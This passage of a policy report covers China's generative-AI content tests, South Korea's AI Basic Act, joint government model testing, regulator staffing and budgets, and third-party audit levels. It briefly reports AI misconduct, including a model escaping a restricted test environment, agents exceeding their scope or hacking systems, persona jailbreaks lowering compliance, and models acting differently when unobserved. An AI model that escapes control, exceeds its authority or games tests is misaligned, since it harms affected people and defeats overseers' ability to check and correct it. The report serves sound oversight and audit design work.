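The standard lists 31 risks in five categories, as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation, shows:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography;
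- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation;
- two problems in sensitive services such as medicine, namely inaccurate and unhelpful answers.

The company tests its model with three sets of questions, which it must update at least monthly.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
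|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for human review and 1,000 for automated review | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks, in each review |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on the first two categories | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

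The third test stops a company from passing the other two with a model that refuses everything. The standard also bars companies from using a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". Human reviewers must find at least 96% of a random sample of 4,000 training items acceptable.

Officials often ask for more than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese company that helps others comply, recommends a refusal rate of at least 97% and a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 content questions. According to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

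### One pass and one failure

Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, ran a similar content test on 20 models. They used 2,100 questions from an existing test suite and 203 new ones about China's constitution, and had three language models judge the answers by majority vote. GLM-4.7 gave compliant answers 91.6% of the time, and the small DeepSeek-7B 86.4%.

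If an official sample of 1,000 questions produced the same rates, GLM-4.7 would give 84 unacceptable answers and DeepSeek-7B would give 136. The limit is 100, so GLM-4.7 would pass the content test and DeepSeek-7B would fail. GLM-4.7 would still have to refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and could refuse no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. Failing any of these three tests would make the model's output non-compliant.

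A model just short of the limit can pass by luck. One with a true rate of 89% would pass a random sample of 1,000 about one time in six, and a company testing its own model could draw another sample if it failed. The verdicts also depend on who judges the answers. When Cui and colleagues had three legal experts judge 249 sampled questions, the experts' agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

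Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly above the best Chinese model in the detailed results. But the standard's question tests don't require testers to try to trick the model. When Cui and colleagues gave models a dangerous persona and told them not to refuse, average compliance fell from 97.0% to 90.6% for the Chinese models and from 88.6% to 61.4% for the others.

### Content rules and unintended aims

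These tests check whether a model's answers comply with content rules, not whether an agent stays within its authority, deceives its monitors or pursues aims that nobody gave it. An agent could break into a stranger's computer without writing anything the rules forbid, and none of the 31 risks corresponds to the scope claim from the first section.

Moonshot's Kimi models illustrate the difference. Kimi K2 scored 96.8% in the study by Cui and colleagues. In August 2026 its successor, Kimi K3, escaped from a restricted test environment at AISI. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models, but even a perfect content score for K3 would not have indicated that it might escape.

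The standard's rule on backdoors, which are behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, comes closest to covering hidden behaviour. Companies must check for backdoors regularly, but the suggested way to assess compliance is to read the company's technical plans and records, not to repeat its checks.

### China's 2026 rules on agents

The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It included no test for these behaviors, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage. China has addressed loss of control in separate guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the subject to a CAC-backed framework from September 2024, which said future AI might seek power and compete with humans for control. The CAC expanded the framework a year later, and China Daily's *Safety framework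 covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government issued version 3.0 in September 2026.

A policy from May 2026 is more specific about agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Standard's version of the same Reuters report. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents, says regulators can use filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors.

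In June China followed this with its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them "digital ID cards" (Cao 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). These could help an investigator find out which agent did something, but not why. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety.

In China, a public agent built on a generative model can already need a filing, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes a little too far in concluding that the Chinese regime reaches agents "not at all". But the filing tests are still about content, so the 2026 rules have narrowed the gap in the coverage of agents more in written requirements than in testing.

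If the mandatory standard includes realistic tests of agents, the CAC could probably apply them before release through the existing filing process, without relying on developers' voluntary cooperation. Filing would still not cover models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is also binding, but it sets duties by the size of a model and does not require approval before release. Its duties for "high-performance" AI apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations), ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators of these systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's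 life, and report on this work.

The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, and whether they apply depends on how people use a system. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both sets of rules. Operators of high-impact AI must have a way for people to intervene, a plan to protect users, and records of their safety work.

The high-performance duties may apply to few models, if any, at first because of the size threshold. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world met the threshold, although the government expected some to do so soon. Training compute also does not measure a model's tendencies, so a smaller model that often exceeded its authority would not be subject to these duties unless its use made it high-impact.

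The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. It can demand data, inspect premises, order corrections and suspend a service it considers a safety threat, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. These powers could help officials check a claim about how a developer tested its model. The ministry can skip an investigation if it already has enough evidence, or if somebody complained for personal gain.

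The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a large developer. An order to suspend a service would be a much stronger threat.

For now, MSIT uses few of these powers. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, MSIT promised at least a year without fines. AlgeriaTech says inspections can continue during this period, but the US International Trade Administration says MSIT will generally postpone investigations too, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. Yoo (2026) also reports that the grace period covers investigations. If Yoo and the Trade Administration are right, MSIT would be unlikely to investigate a doubtful alignment claim before late January 2027 unless someone had already suffered serious harm.

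IAPP's *South Korea’s AI act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the government deliberately weakened the law and quotes ministry documents that compare the grace period's effect to a "regulatory moratorium". The ministry says it wants to help companies adjust, and it has opened a help desk and published guidelines, including some on the safety of advanced AI.

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within ETRI, a state-funded research institute. It provides technical expertise by studying risks and developing evaluations, while the ministry keeps the enforcement powers. The Act gives the institute a basis in law, which AISI and its American counterpart lack.

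### Joint tests by government institutes

The Korean institute also takes part in joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, which does not include China, started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

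The first exercise, in 2024, was a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text. The main purpose was to find out what makes joint testing difficult.

In early 2025 Singapore led a larger exercise to test whether safeguards work across languages. The participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the language models that graded the answers, which the participants compared with human reviewers. A country that relied on an automated grader checked only in English could therefore misjudge a model in its own language.

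A third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. This came closer to testing alignment than China's question banks do, because an agent that leaks a customer's data may be doing something nobody asked for. The participants focused on how to test agents rather than ranking the models.

Two laboratories can test the same model competently and still get different scores. One may run a compressed copy of the model, word the instructions differently, allow more steps or use another grader. OpenAI and AISI used quite different tests and reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its scope. If laboratories first agree on the tasks and settings, they can more easily trace any remaining difference in their results.

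Small countries gain the most from sharing this work. An institute with a few specialists can reuse tests and software that would be expensive to build alone, and can contribute reviewers who know the local language and law. But membership doesn't give them the right to see unreleased models, so a small country that doubts a claim about such a model still needs the developer's cooperation or a larger partner's results.

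## The staff, skills and budget a regulator needs

A small institute can borrow tests and software from its partners, but it still needs people who can run them and judge the results. An audit of an alignment claim involves at least nine kinds of work. One person can sometimes do two of them, particularly in a small team.

### The roles in an audit

| Role | Work in an audit | What goes wrong without it | Share or hire in? |
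|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Builds realistic test environments, runs the tests and repairs them | The model spots an obvious fake, or a broken tool looks like misbehaviour | Share the software but employ the engineers |
| Alignment researcher | Works out what would disprove a claim and designs situations in which that could happen | The tests measure ability instead of the claim | Employ a few and get help from partners with new methods |
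| Interpretability researcher | Studies the model's internals, for example with probes | The regulator gets access to the weights and can't use it | Share between institutes or hire for a case |
| Statistician | Decides how many runs a claim needs and what the results prove | Repeated runs of a few scenarios pass for independent evidence | Share |
| Security specialist | Protects the developer's secrets and analyses what an agent did to other systems | A leak makes every developer resist access | Employ for protection and borrow for analysis |
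| Incident investigator | Reconstructs events from logs and looks for missing records | The regulator accepts the developer's first selection of files | Keep a small core and borrow more in a crisis |
| Domain expert | Judges specialist content, such as advice on pathogens or work on a client's accounts | A plausible answer passes for a correct or harmless one | Hire for a case |
| Lawyer | Chooses the legal power, drafts requests and defends the decision | A court throws out a sound finding because of a procedural mistake | Employ, with outside help in court |
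| Case manager | Tracks deadlines, documents and new model versions | Nobody notices that a reply is incomplete or a finding out of date | Employ |

Sharing staff between regulators works best when the work is the same in every country. A statistician corrects for repeated scenarios the same way in Seoul as in Brussels, but a lawyer's work depends on the regulator's legal powers in each country. A regulator should also employ enough alignment researchers to challenge a contractor's conclusions, because without them it can only pass those conclusions on.

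The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals to apply for about 40 contract posts in 2027, if the budget allows. The technology posts cover ten specialisms. One of these, "AI safety specialists", combines evaluations, interpretability, alignment, attacks on models and risk management. Few people are good at all five, so the Office will presumably need to hire several people to cover them.

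The ten specialisms don't include statistics. The closest roles are social scientists who run experiments and analysts who make forecasts. Without a statistician, the AI Office could run excellent tests and still overstate what a clean record proves. The Commission could fill this gap cheaply by borrowing someone from Eurostat, its statistical office.

The operations posts matter more than their title suggests, because the work includes spotting inconsistencies and missed deadlines in dealings with providers. This requires no model testing, but someone has to read every reply to the Office's formal requests, chase overdue ones and compare the answers with each company's earlier statements.

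Security staff are easier to share. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already supports the Commission department that the Office belongs to. Anthropic has also offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

### What existing bodies have

Published counts of the AI Office's staff range from about 125 to 165, mostly because they come from different dates. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff when it opened that June. A later European Commission page listed more than 125. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave the same figure in autumn 2025 and said the Office wanted 35 more people by the end of that year.

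In 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission told the European Parliament that the Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff (quoted in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). The Office therefore seems to have taken about two years to reach the size planned for its first day.

The highest figure, roughly 165, comes from the news site Forkast and is the least reliable. It equals the old total of 125 plus the 40 posts planned for 2027, so it may be a forecast rather than a count.

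Far fewer people supervise the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In July, Stan (2026) reported 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times figure of about 40 from September. These figures are probably for the same unit at different times, and Virkkunen's is the official one.

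AP reported in July that the Office was expanding by 38 people who would monitor AI companies. These may be new staff, but 38 is so close to the other figures that AP may have been describing much of the existing unit. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* had reported a plan for 53 more staff. Some of them were to run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision, so fewer than 53 would have worked on frontier models.

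The UK's AISI is larger, with about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It has over 100 technical staff according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, Britain's science and technology department. DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". That is a 9% cut in the first year, and inflation will further reduce the money's value over the next three. These plans may change, because a minister said in July 2026 that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Computer Weekly).

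The American centre, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer says AISI has almost six times the centre's funding, while AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts the centre's budget at one-eighth of AISI's. Both ratios can be right, because at $1.35 to the pound, an AISI budget of £66 million is about six times $15 million, and one of £60 million is about eight times $10 million.

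| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 (2026, before August) | About 250 (August 2025) | Less than a third of AISI's (mid-2026) |
| Technical staff | Most of the safety unit (2026) | Over 100 (2025–26) | – |
| Staff on frontier safety | Over 40 (2026, before August) | Its main work, so probably most technical staff | – |
| Budget | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) | £66 million (2025/26), then £60 million a year | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan (2026) |
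| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | Above typical civil service pay (2025) | – |

The budgets of the AI Office and AISI cover different things. The AI Office also promotes AI in Europe and helps national authorities, so only part of its money goes to supervising models. AISI spends some of its money on research that no regulator would have to do. Still, AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as the AI safety unit in Brussels, even though it doesn't have to answer complaints, defend fines or enforce deadlines.

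### How many people the audits would take

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the number of staff a regulator would need. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

Suppose developers make 15 major releases a year, and the regulator assigns eight people to each one for six weeks. Each team has three evaluation engineers, two alignment researchers, an interpretability researcher, a statistician and a security specialist. Six weeks would cover the 20 business days of access in the EU's code and leave about two weeks to prepare the tests and write up the results.

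This comes to 15 × 8 × 6 = 720 person-weeks. At 40 working weeks a year, the regulator would need 18 full-time staff.

| Assumption | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 15 releases, eight people for six weeks each | 720 | 18 |
| 30 releases instead of 15 | 1,440 | 36 |
| Automated testing cuts each audit to four weeks | 480 | 12 |
| One repeat audit per release, at half the effort | 1,080 | 27 |
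| All three changes together | 1,440 | 36 |

Automated testing saves a third of the work in this example, but repeat audits and faster releases add back more than that. The saving may be smaller in practice, because automation mostly speeds up running the tests. People still have to check that the scenarios are realistic, read the worrying transcripts and argue with the developer about what they mean.

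The average of 18 staff is enough for only two audits at a time, and running a third in the same six weeks would take 24 people in total. Each role with one person per audit, such as the statistician, takes 90 person-weeks a year, or 2.25 full-time staff, so the regulator needs three people in each of these roles unless it shares them. Rounding up every role to whole people raises the total from 18 to 21.

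A regulator also needs staff for work outside planned audits. Suppose six engineers maintain the testing tools, and four incidents a year each occupy six people for eight weeks. That adds almost 11 staff. If handling replies from 30 companies takes two people two weeks per company, that adds another three. Including planned audits, the total is about 32, not counting managers and procurement, and it rises to about 50 if releases double.

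The AI Office's safety unit is within this range, but it can't spend all its time on audits. The Commission's job notice also mentions monitoring the market, working with member states and other countries, and helping to write policy. The Office could probably audit the most important releases each year, but auditing every major release would leave little time for anything else.

### The targets others have proposed

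According to Christoph, a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups that wrote to EU leaders in November, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article, reports that eight think tanks later asked for the same number in an open letter. The signatories may have adopted Pour Demain's figure, so their request doesn't independently confirm it.

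According to Christoph's summary, Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work. That finding supports hiring more people but doesn't justify choosing 160 over 100 or 250.

If half of a staff of 160 did audits and the rest handled tools, incidents, legal work and management, the illustrative calculation would give the auditors 3,200 person-weeks a year. That would cover about 44 releases, each with one repeat audit at half the effort. This is far more than 15 releases, but a staff of 160 could be reasonable by 2030 if developers release models faster or if each audit takes longer than six weeks.

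In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, demanded at least 200 staff for the AI Office's compliance and safety units. Transformer's article on his demand gives no calculation for the number. It isn't directly comparable with Pour Demain's number because the compliance unit also deals with AI products and banned practices. A later change in EU law gave the Office more products to supervise, which, as Christoph points out, makes the staff shortage worse.

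Either target needs a hiring plan. To grow from 40 people to 160 in four years, the safety unit would have to add 30 a year and replace everyone who leaves. The 40 posts planned for 2027 are unlikely to cover the first year, because the safety unit has to share them with the compliance unit and some are for lawyers and paralegals. According to the site AI Founders, the present team is likely to act mainly on complaints, and systematic enforcement would become realistic with about 80 people. This is only the site's opinion, but it suggests that the Office would benefit from hiring well before the unit reached 160.

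### What the computing costs

Help Net Security reported that one of AISI's hacking exercises cost $168 per run. At that rate, a test with 450 runs, like AISI's scope test, would cost about $76,000 per model, or $1.1 million for 15 releases.

Checking for rare failures costs more. At the same price, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 for a single claim about each of the 15 models would cost about $7.5 million. That is three-quarters of CAISSI's regular annual budget, but only about 9% of AISI's.

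These figures are for long hacking exercises, and most alignment tests are probably cheaper. But they exclude the cost of analysing the transcripts. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's $400,000 in credits came to roughly $300 per transcript. Those transcripts were unusually long, but the example shows that analysing a run can cost more than producing it.

A developer could supply the computing power for free, as OpenAI did, but the regulator would then depend on the company it was investigating. The regulator could run out of credits just as it found something interesting. A public budget for computing avoids that dependence. DSIT's published plan doesn't show how much of AISI's money goes on computing, so it is little help to other governments setting such a budget.

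### Why hiring is difficult

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring technical staff. The AI Office's advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 are good by European standards, and EU staff pay little tax. But technical workers at the leading developers can easily earn more than $1 million a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales also leave little room to negotiate with a candidate who has a better offer.

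The hiring procedure makes this worse. Applicants must register in an EU database and pass a general multiple-choice test and an interview. Transformer reports that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Office's safety unit had no head in autumn 2025, after the rules on general-purpose models had taken effect.

The contract may put people off too. The European Commission (2026) advertised a legal post with a one-year first contract, including nine months of probation, renewable for up to six years in total. Specialists with permanent jobs would have to give them up, and probably move to Brussels, for a first contract with three months left after probation.

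Only EU citizens can apply, and they must know two official EU languages. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many of the best people move to the United States or cities such as London and Paris. The Commission also wants a balance of nationalities. In its notice, it particularly encourages applicants from 14 underrepresented countries, though it reserves no posts and promises to choose on merit. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks the pressure for balance comes from politics rather than a formal rule.

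In the United States, security clearances restrict the pool of candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does some of its testing in classified settings, where foreign researchers usually can't work. Politics may also discourage applicants, since the White House removed one of the centre's directors within days of the appointment.

AISI has avoided some of these problems. It pays more than the civil service normally does, accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and has a structure meant to free it from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025. But AISI also has the advantage of being in London and mostly does research rather than enforcement, so it is hard to tell which of these differences matters most. A regulator that copied only the pay might not get the same results.

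### Which remedies would help

The AI Office could afford to pay a small team more. An extra $100,000 a year for each of 40 specialists would cost $4 million, or about 7% of the office's reported budget. This would not match a developer's offer, but it could be enough for people who want to do public work and can't accept the current pay cut. The difficulty is mostly legal and political, because the Commission would have to pay a young engineer more than many senior officials.

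Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the regulator for a limited time, are quicker. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* explains that Britain and Singapore run such schemes for their civil services, and that Canada wants to bring in 50 outside leaders. It warns that borrowed expertise can make a regulator more dependent if nobody inside learns from it. An engineer on loan from OpenAI couldn't credibly audit OpenAI, and Anthropic would object to showing that person its secrets, so universities and other countries' institutes are better sources of staff for alignment audits.

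Fellowships and research grants can widen the pool of qualified staff over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round and also offers researchers computing power. Some of those researchers may later work for a regulator, but many will presumably join a developer. The fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Developer funding is fine for general research, but a regulator shouldn't let developers pay for a fellow who audits them.

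Expert panels are cheap and easy to set up. The EU's Scientific Panel can advise on difficult cases, but its members cannot replace employees who spend six weeks on an audit. A panel's membership can also skew its advice. Von Knebel gives the example of an earlier EU expert group on AI, which had only four ethicists among its 52 members and dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens.

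Charging developers would fund the regulator without taxes. The $7.5 million computing bill above comes to $500,000 per release, which a large developer could easily pay. But von Knebel uses two American regulators to show the danger of relying on fees. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and approvals have become faster while more medicines have been withdrawn for safety reasons. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration came to depend more on manufacturers' fees while Boeing won the right to certify much of its own work.

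Lobbying and lack of expertise also contributed to these failures, so the examples don't prove that fees caused them. They are still a good reason to separate a regulator's funding from its decisions. A legislature could charge every large developer a fixed levy, whether or not it released a model that year, and set the regulator's budget independently. The regulator's funding would then not depend on how quickly it approved models or whether it found fault with them.

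Better pay and faster hiring would help the core team most. The other remedies are more useful for occasional needs, such as advice from a domain expert or a second opinion on a new method. None of them would produce many experienced alignment auditors by next year, because hardly anyone has done the job.

### Staff who come from developers or leave for them

The people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. The AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google. At AISI, Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung previously worked at OpenAI, as did CAISI's Paul Christiano. Such staff know where a developer keeps its records and which explanations don't make sense. A regulator that refused to hire them would gain some independence, but the problems it missed would probably outweigh that benefit.

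Regulators face the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve private interests instead of the public's. Von Knebel describes three forms. Material capture works through money and jobs. In cultural capture, officials come to see people in the industry as members of their own group, or defer to them because of their status. Information capture happens when a regulator depends on the facts a company chooses to supply, or receives more than it can sort through.

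Cultural capture is easy to imagine in a field this small, where an auditor may be checking a former colleague's work. Information capture could happen even if every auditor were loyal to the public, because spotting incomplete records, as the Hugging Face investigators did, takes skill and time.

Research on officials who later join industry is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, presumably because toughness is a sign of competence. An auditor who wants a well-paid job later would have a reason to do thorough work now. Other evidence shows that commissioners who later join industry favour it more in their final year in office. Both findings could be true if the prospect of a job improves officials' work for most of their time in office and distorts it near the end. However, this evidence comes from other industries, and AI careers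 move faster.

The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for companies they supervised. It directly addresses the problem of the final year, but makes the regulator's jobs less attractive. The deterrent effect would be particularly strong at the AI Office, where new contract staff have to leave after six years at most. Many engineers would refuse the job because a two-year ban would keep them away from the employers most likely to want them.

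A strict ban that halves the number of applicants could make capture worse, because it might leave a regulator with very independent staff but too few of them to check anything. Von Knebel notes that understaffed regulators depend more heavily on companies for information and help. A shorter ban, perhaps with pay, would be a better compromise for technical staff. Senior officials who decide on fines could reasonably face a longer ban, because there are fewer of them and their decisions matter more.

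Other safeguards would lose the regulator less expertise. Staff should sell their shares in AI developers before they start, especially now that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list on the stock market. They should also stay out of cases involving a recent employer, and report any talks with a prospective employer as soon as they begin. In its notices, the AI Office says that conflict-of-interest rules apply but doesn't spell them out. Such rules should cover lawyers as well as engineers, since the Office accepts experience gained by representing the companies it regulates.

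Barring staff from audits of their former employers can leave a regulator short of specialists. If it has three interpretability researchers and two of them came from OpenAI, only one can work on an audit of OpenAI, and nobody can if that person is busy with another audit. The regulator can reduce the problem by recruiting from several developers and from universities, or by borrowing a specialist from a partner institute for that audit.

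A regulator can also make favouritism easier for outsiders to spot. Two Peruvian regulators publish a table of the comments they receive on proposed rules, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. An AI regulator could do the same with developers' objections to its draft findings, leaving out trade secrets. If auditors softened a conclusion after the developer complained, readers would see the complaint and the auditors' stated reason for accepting it.

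## Using outside auditors under public supervision

A regulator that can't hire enough specialists can leave some of the auditing to private firms and supervise them. Financial regulators have long worked this way. Accounting firms check companies' books, while public authorities set the rules and punish bad audits. Brundage and colleagues want a similar system for frontier AI, in which private auditors would do most of the auditing.

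### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues think most governments are too slow and have too few experts to do the audits alone. Models change quickly, and auditing them takes deep technical knowledge and long access to confidential material. The AI Office's trouble hiring supports this view. Private auditors who work with several developers can also compare them and spread good practice, although a public institute such as AISI can do the same.

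They also want to limit any one institution's power over AI. Governments already regulate AI and handle its role in national security, and a private profession of auditors would stop them from also controlling every judgement about a model. This worry became more concrete in June 2026, when White House officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments.

They want governments to set minimum standards for auditors' competence and independence, license or supervise auditors, and punish negligent or misleading audits, rather than leave auditing to a purely private market.

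The main weakness of using outside auditors is that there are too few of them. The paper estimates that at the end of 2025, specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety tests. METR had 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Private firms would recruit from the same small pool as regulators, and could usually pay more. The paper proposes training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. A law that required audits before there were enough auditors would encourage hurried audits.

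### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far an auditor's conclusion depends on trusting the company. The table applies them to the narrow scope claim from the first section, that a named model attempts any listed action in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. The conclusions in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) | What an auditor could say about the scope claim |
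|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already | "The version we received stayed below the limit in our tests" |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | "We reproduced some of the developer's tests, and customers get the version we tested" |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | "The result still holds after the latest updates, and we have seen the tests of internal models" |
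| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | "The developer could not have hidden results that contradict the claim" |

At AAL-1, a small team tests one system through a programming interface. The team has access to several versions of the model and to its chain of thought, and can switch off filters, but it largely takes the company's statements at face value. The paper describes METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first audits of this kind. METR had similar access when it tested Claude Opus 5.5.

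An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It examines some of the model's internals, samples training and testing logs, interviews staff and repeats some of the developer's tests. These checks should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results in the areas the auditor samples, but they would probably miss a careful fraud or a problem elsewhere in the company.

AAL-3 auditors have white-box access to all models and may examine any system or decision. They also track the company's computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would show up as unaccounted-for use. At AAL-4, auditors assume the company is trying to cheat. They add tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate teams, and they borrow their standard of proof from arms control. The dates for both levels depend on heavy investment, and the cost estimates are very uncertain.

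The levels work well for claims about process. An AAL-2 auditor could sample the records of what graders saw during GPT-6 Astra's training, and an AAL-3 auditor could examine all of them. The levels work less well for claims about tendencies, because most of the extra effort at higher levels guards against a dishonest company, not a model that behaves differently in tests. An AAL-4 auditor might prove that OpenAI had handed over every log and still not know how Astra behaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched. The paper lists unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the things AAL-3 leaves open. A regulator should make auditors state this limit next to the level, since customers could easily take "high assurance" to mean a well-aligned model.

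The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Tests for the state to run itself

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that public bodies should take a direct part in the most sensitive tests. They compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, and divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the security evidence, and public bodies judged only the auditors.

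For AI, this means officials, or experts they appoint, should help run grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks. Private firms under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box tests. In an alignment audit, a private firm might count how often a model exceeds its scope in a fixed set of tasks, while a public team fine-tunes the model to look for hidden abilities. Stein and colleagues also suggest including senior staff from the developer in the public team. These staff could help with the equipment but shouldn't help judge their own company's claim.

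The study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Some of its measures are crude, such as counting news search results to gauge public interest. Its staffing estimate of hundreds of people is also shaky, because the result depends on which agency is scaled up to a $25 billion AI industry. Scaling up from medical devices gave 100 to 200 staff, while scaling up from nuclear cybersecurity, which actually had 40 staff, gave 1,250 to 2,000.

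The two papers mainly disagree about who should examine a model's internals. Brundage and colleagues would trust private auditors with this at AAL-3 and expect to need government involvement only at AAL-4. There is a good argument for involving the state earlier when the claims are about alignment. Much of the evidence will stay confidential, so the public has to trust whoever saw it. A public tester doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. AISI could contradict OpenAI about Astra's scope without losing a fee, though it risked losing access.

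### The laws in Illinois and California

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the third American state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, but the first to make them hire an outside auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must have an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

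The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models, and summarize for the state the risks from its internal use of models. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The auditor therefore has to consider whether the developer's published risk claims are true, including some claims about alignment.

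The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only if a single incident could reach the same threshold of deaths, injuries or damage as in the federal FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's "low" rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment would clearly be relevant, but a claim that a coding agent respects its users' limits might not be.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The Act doesn't expressly mention running tests on the model, so a developer might offer only documents. The developer can also require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although Brundage and colleagues say no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier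 AI.

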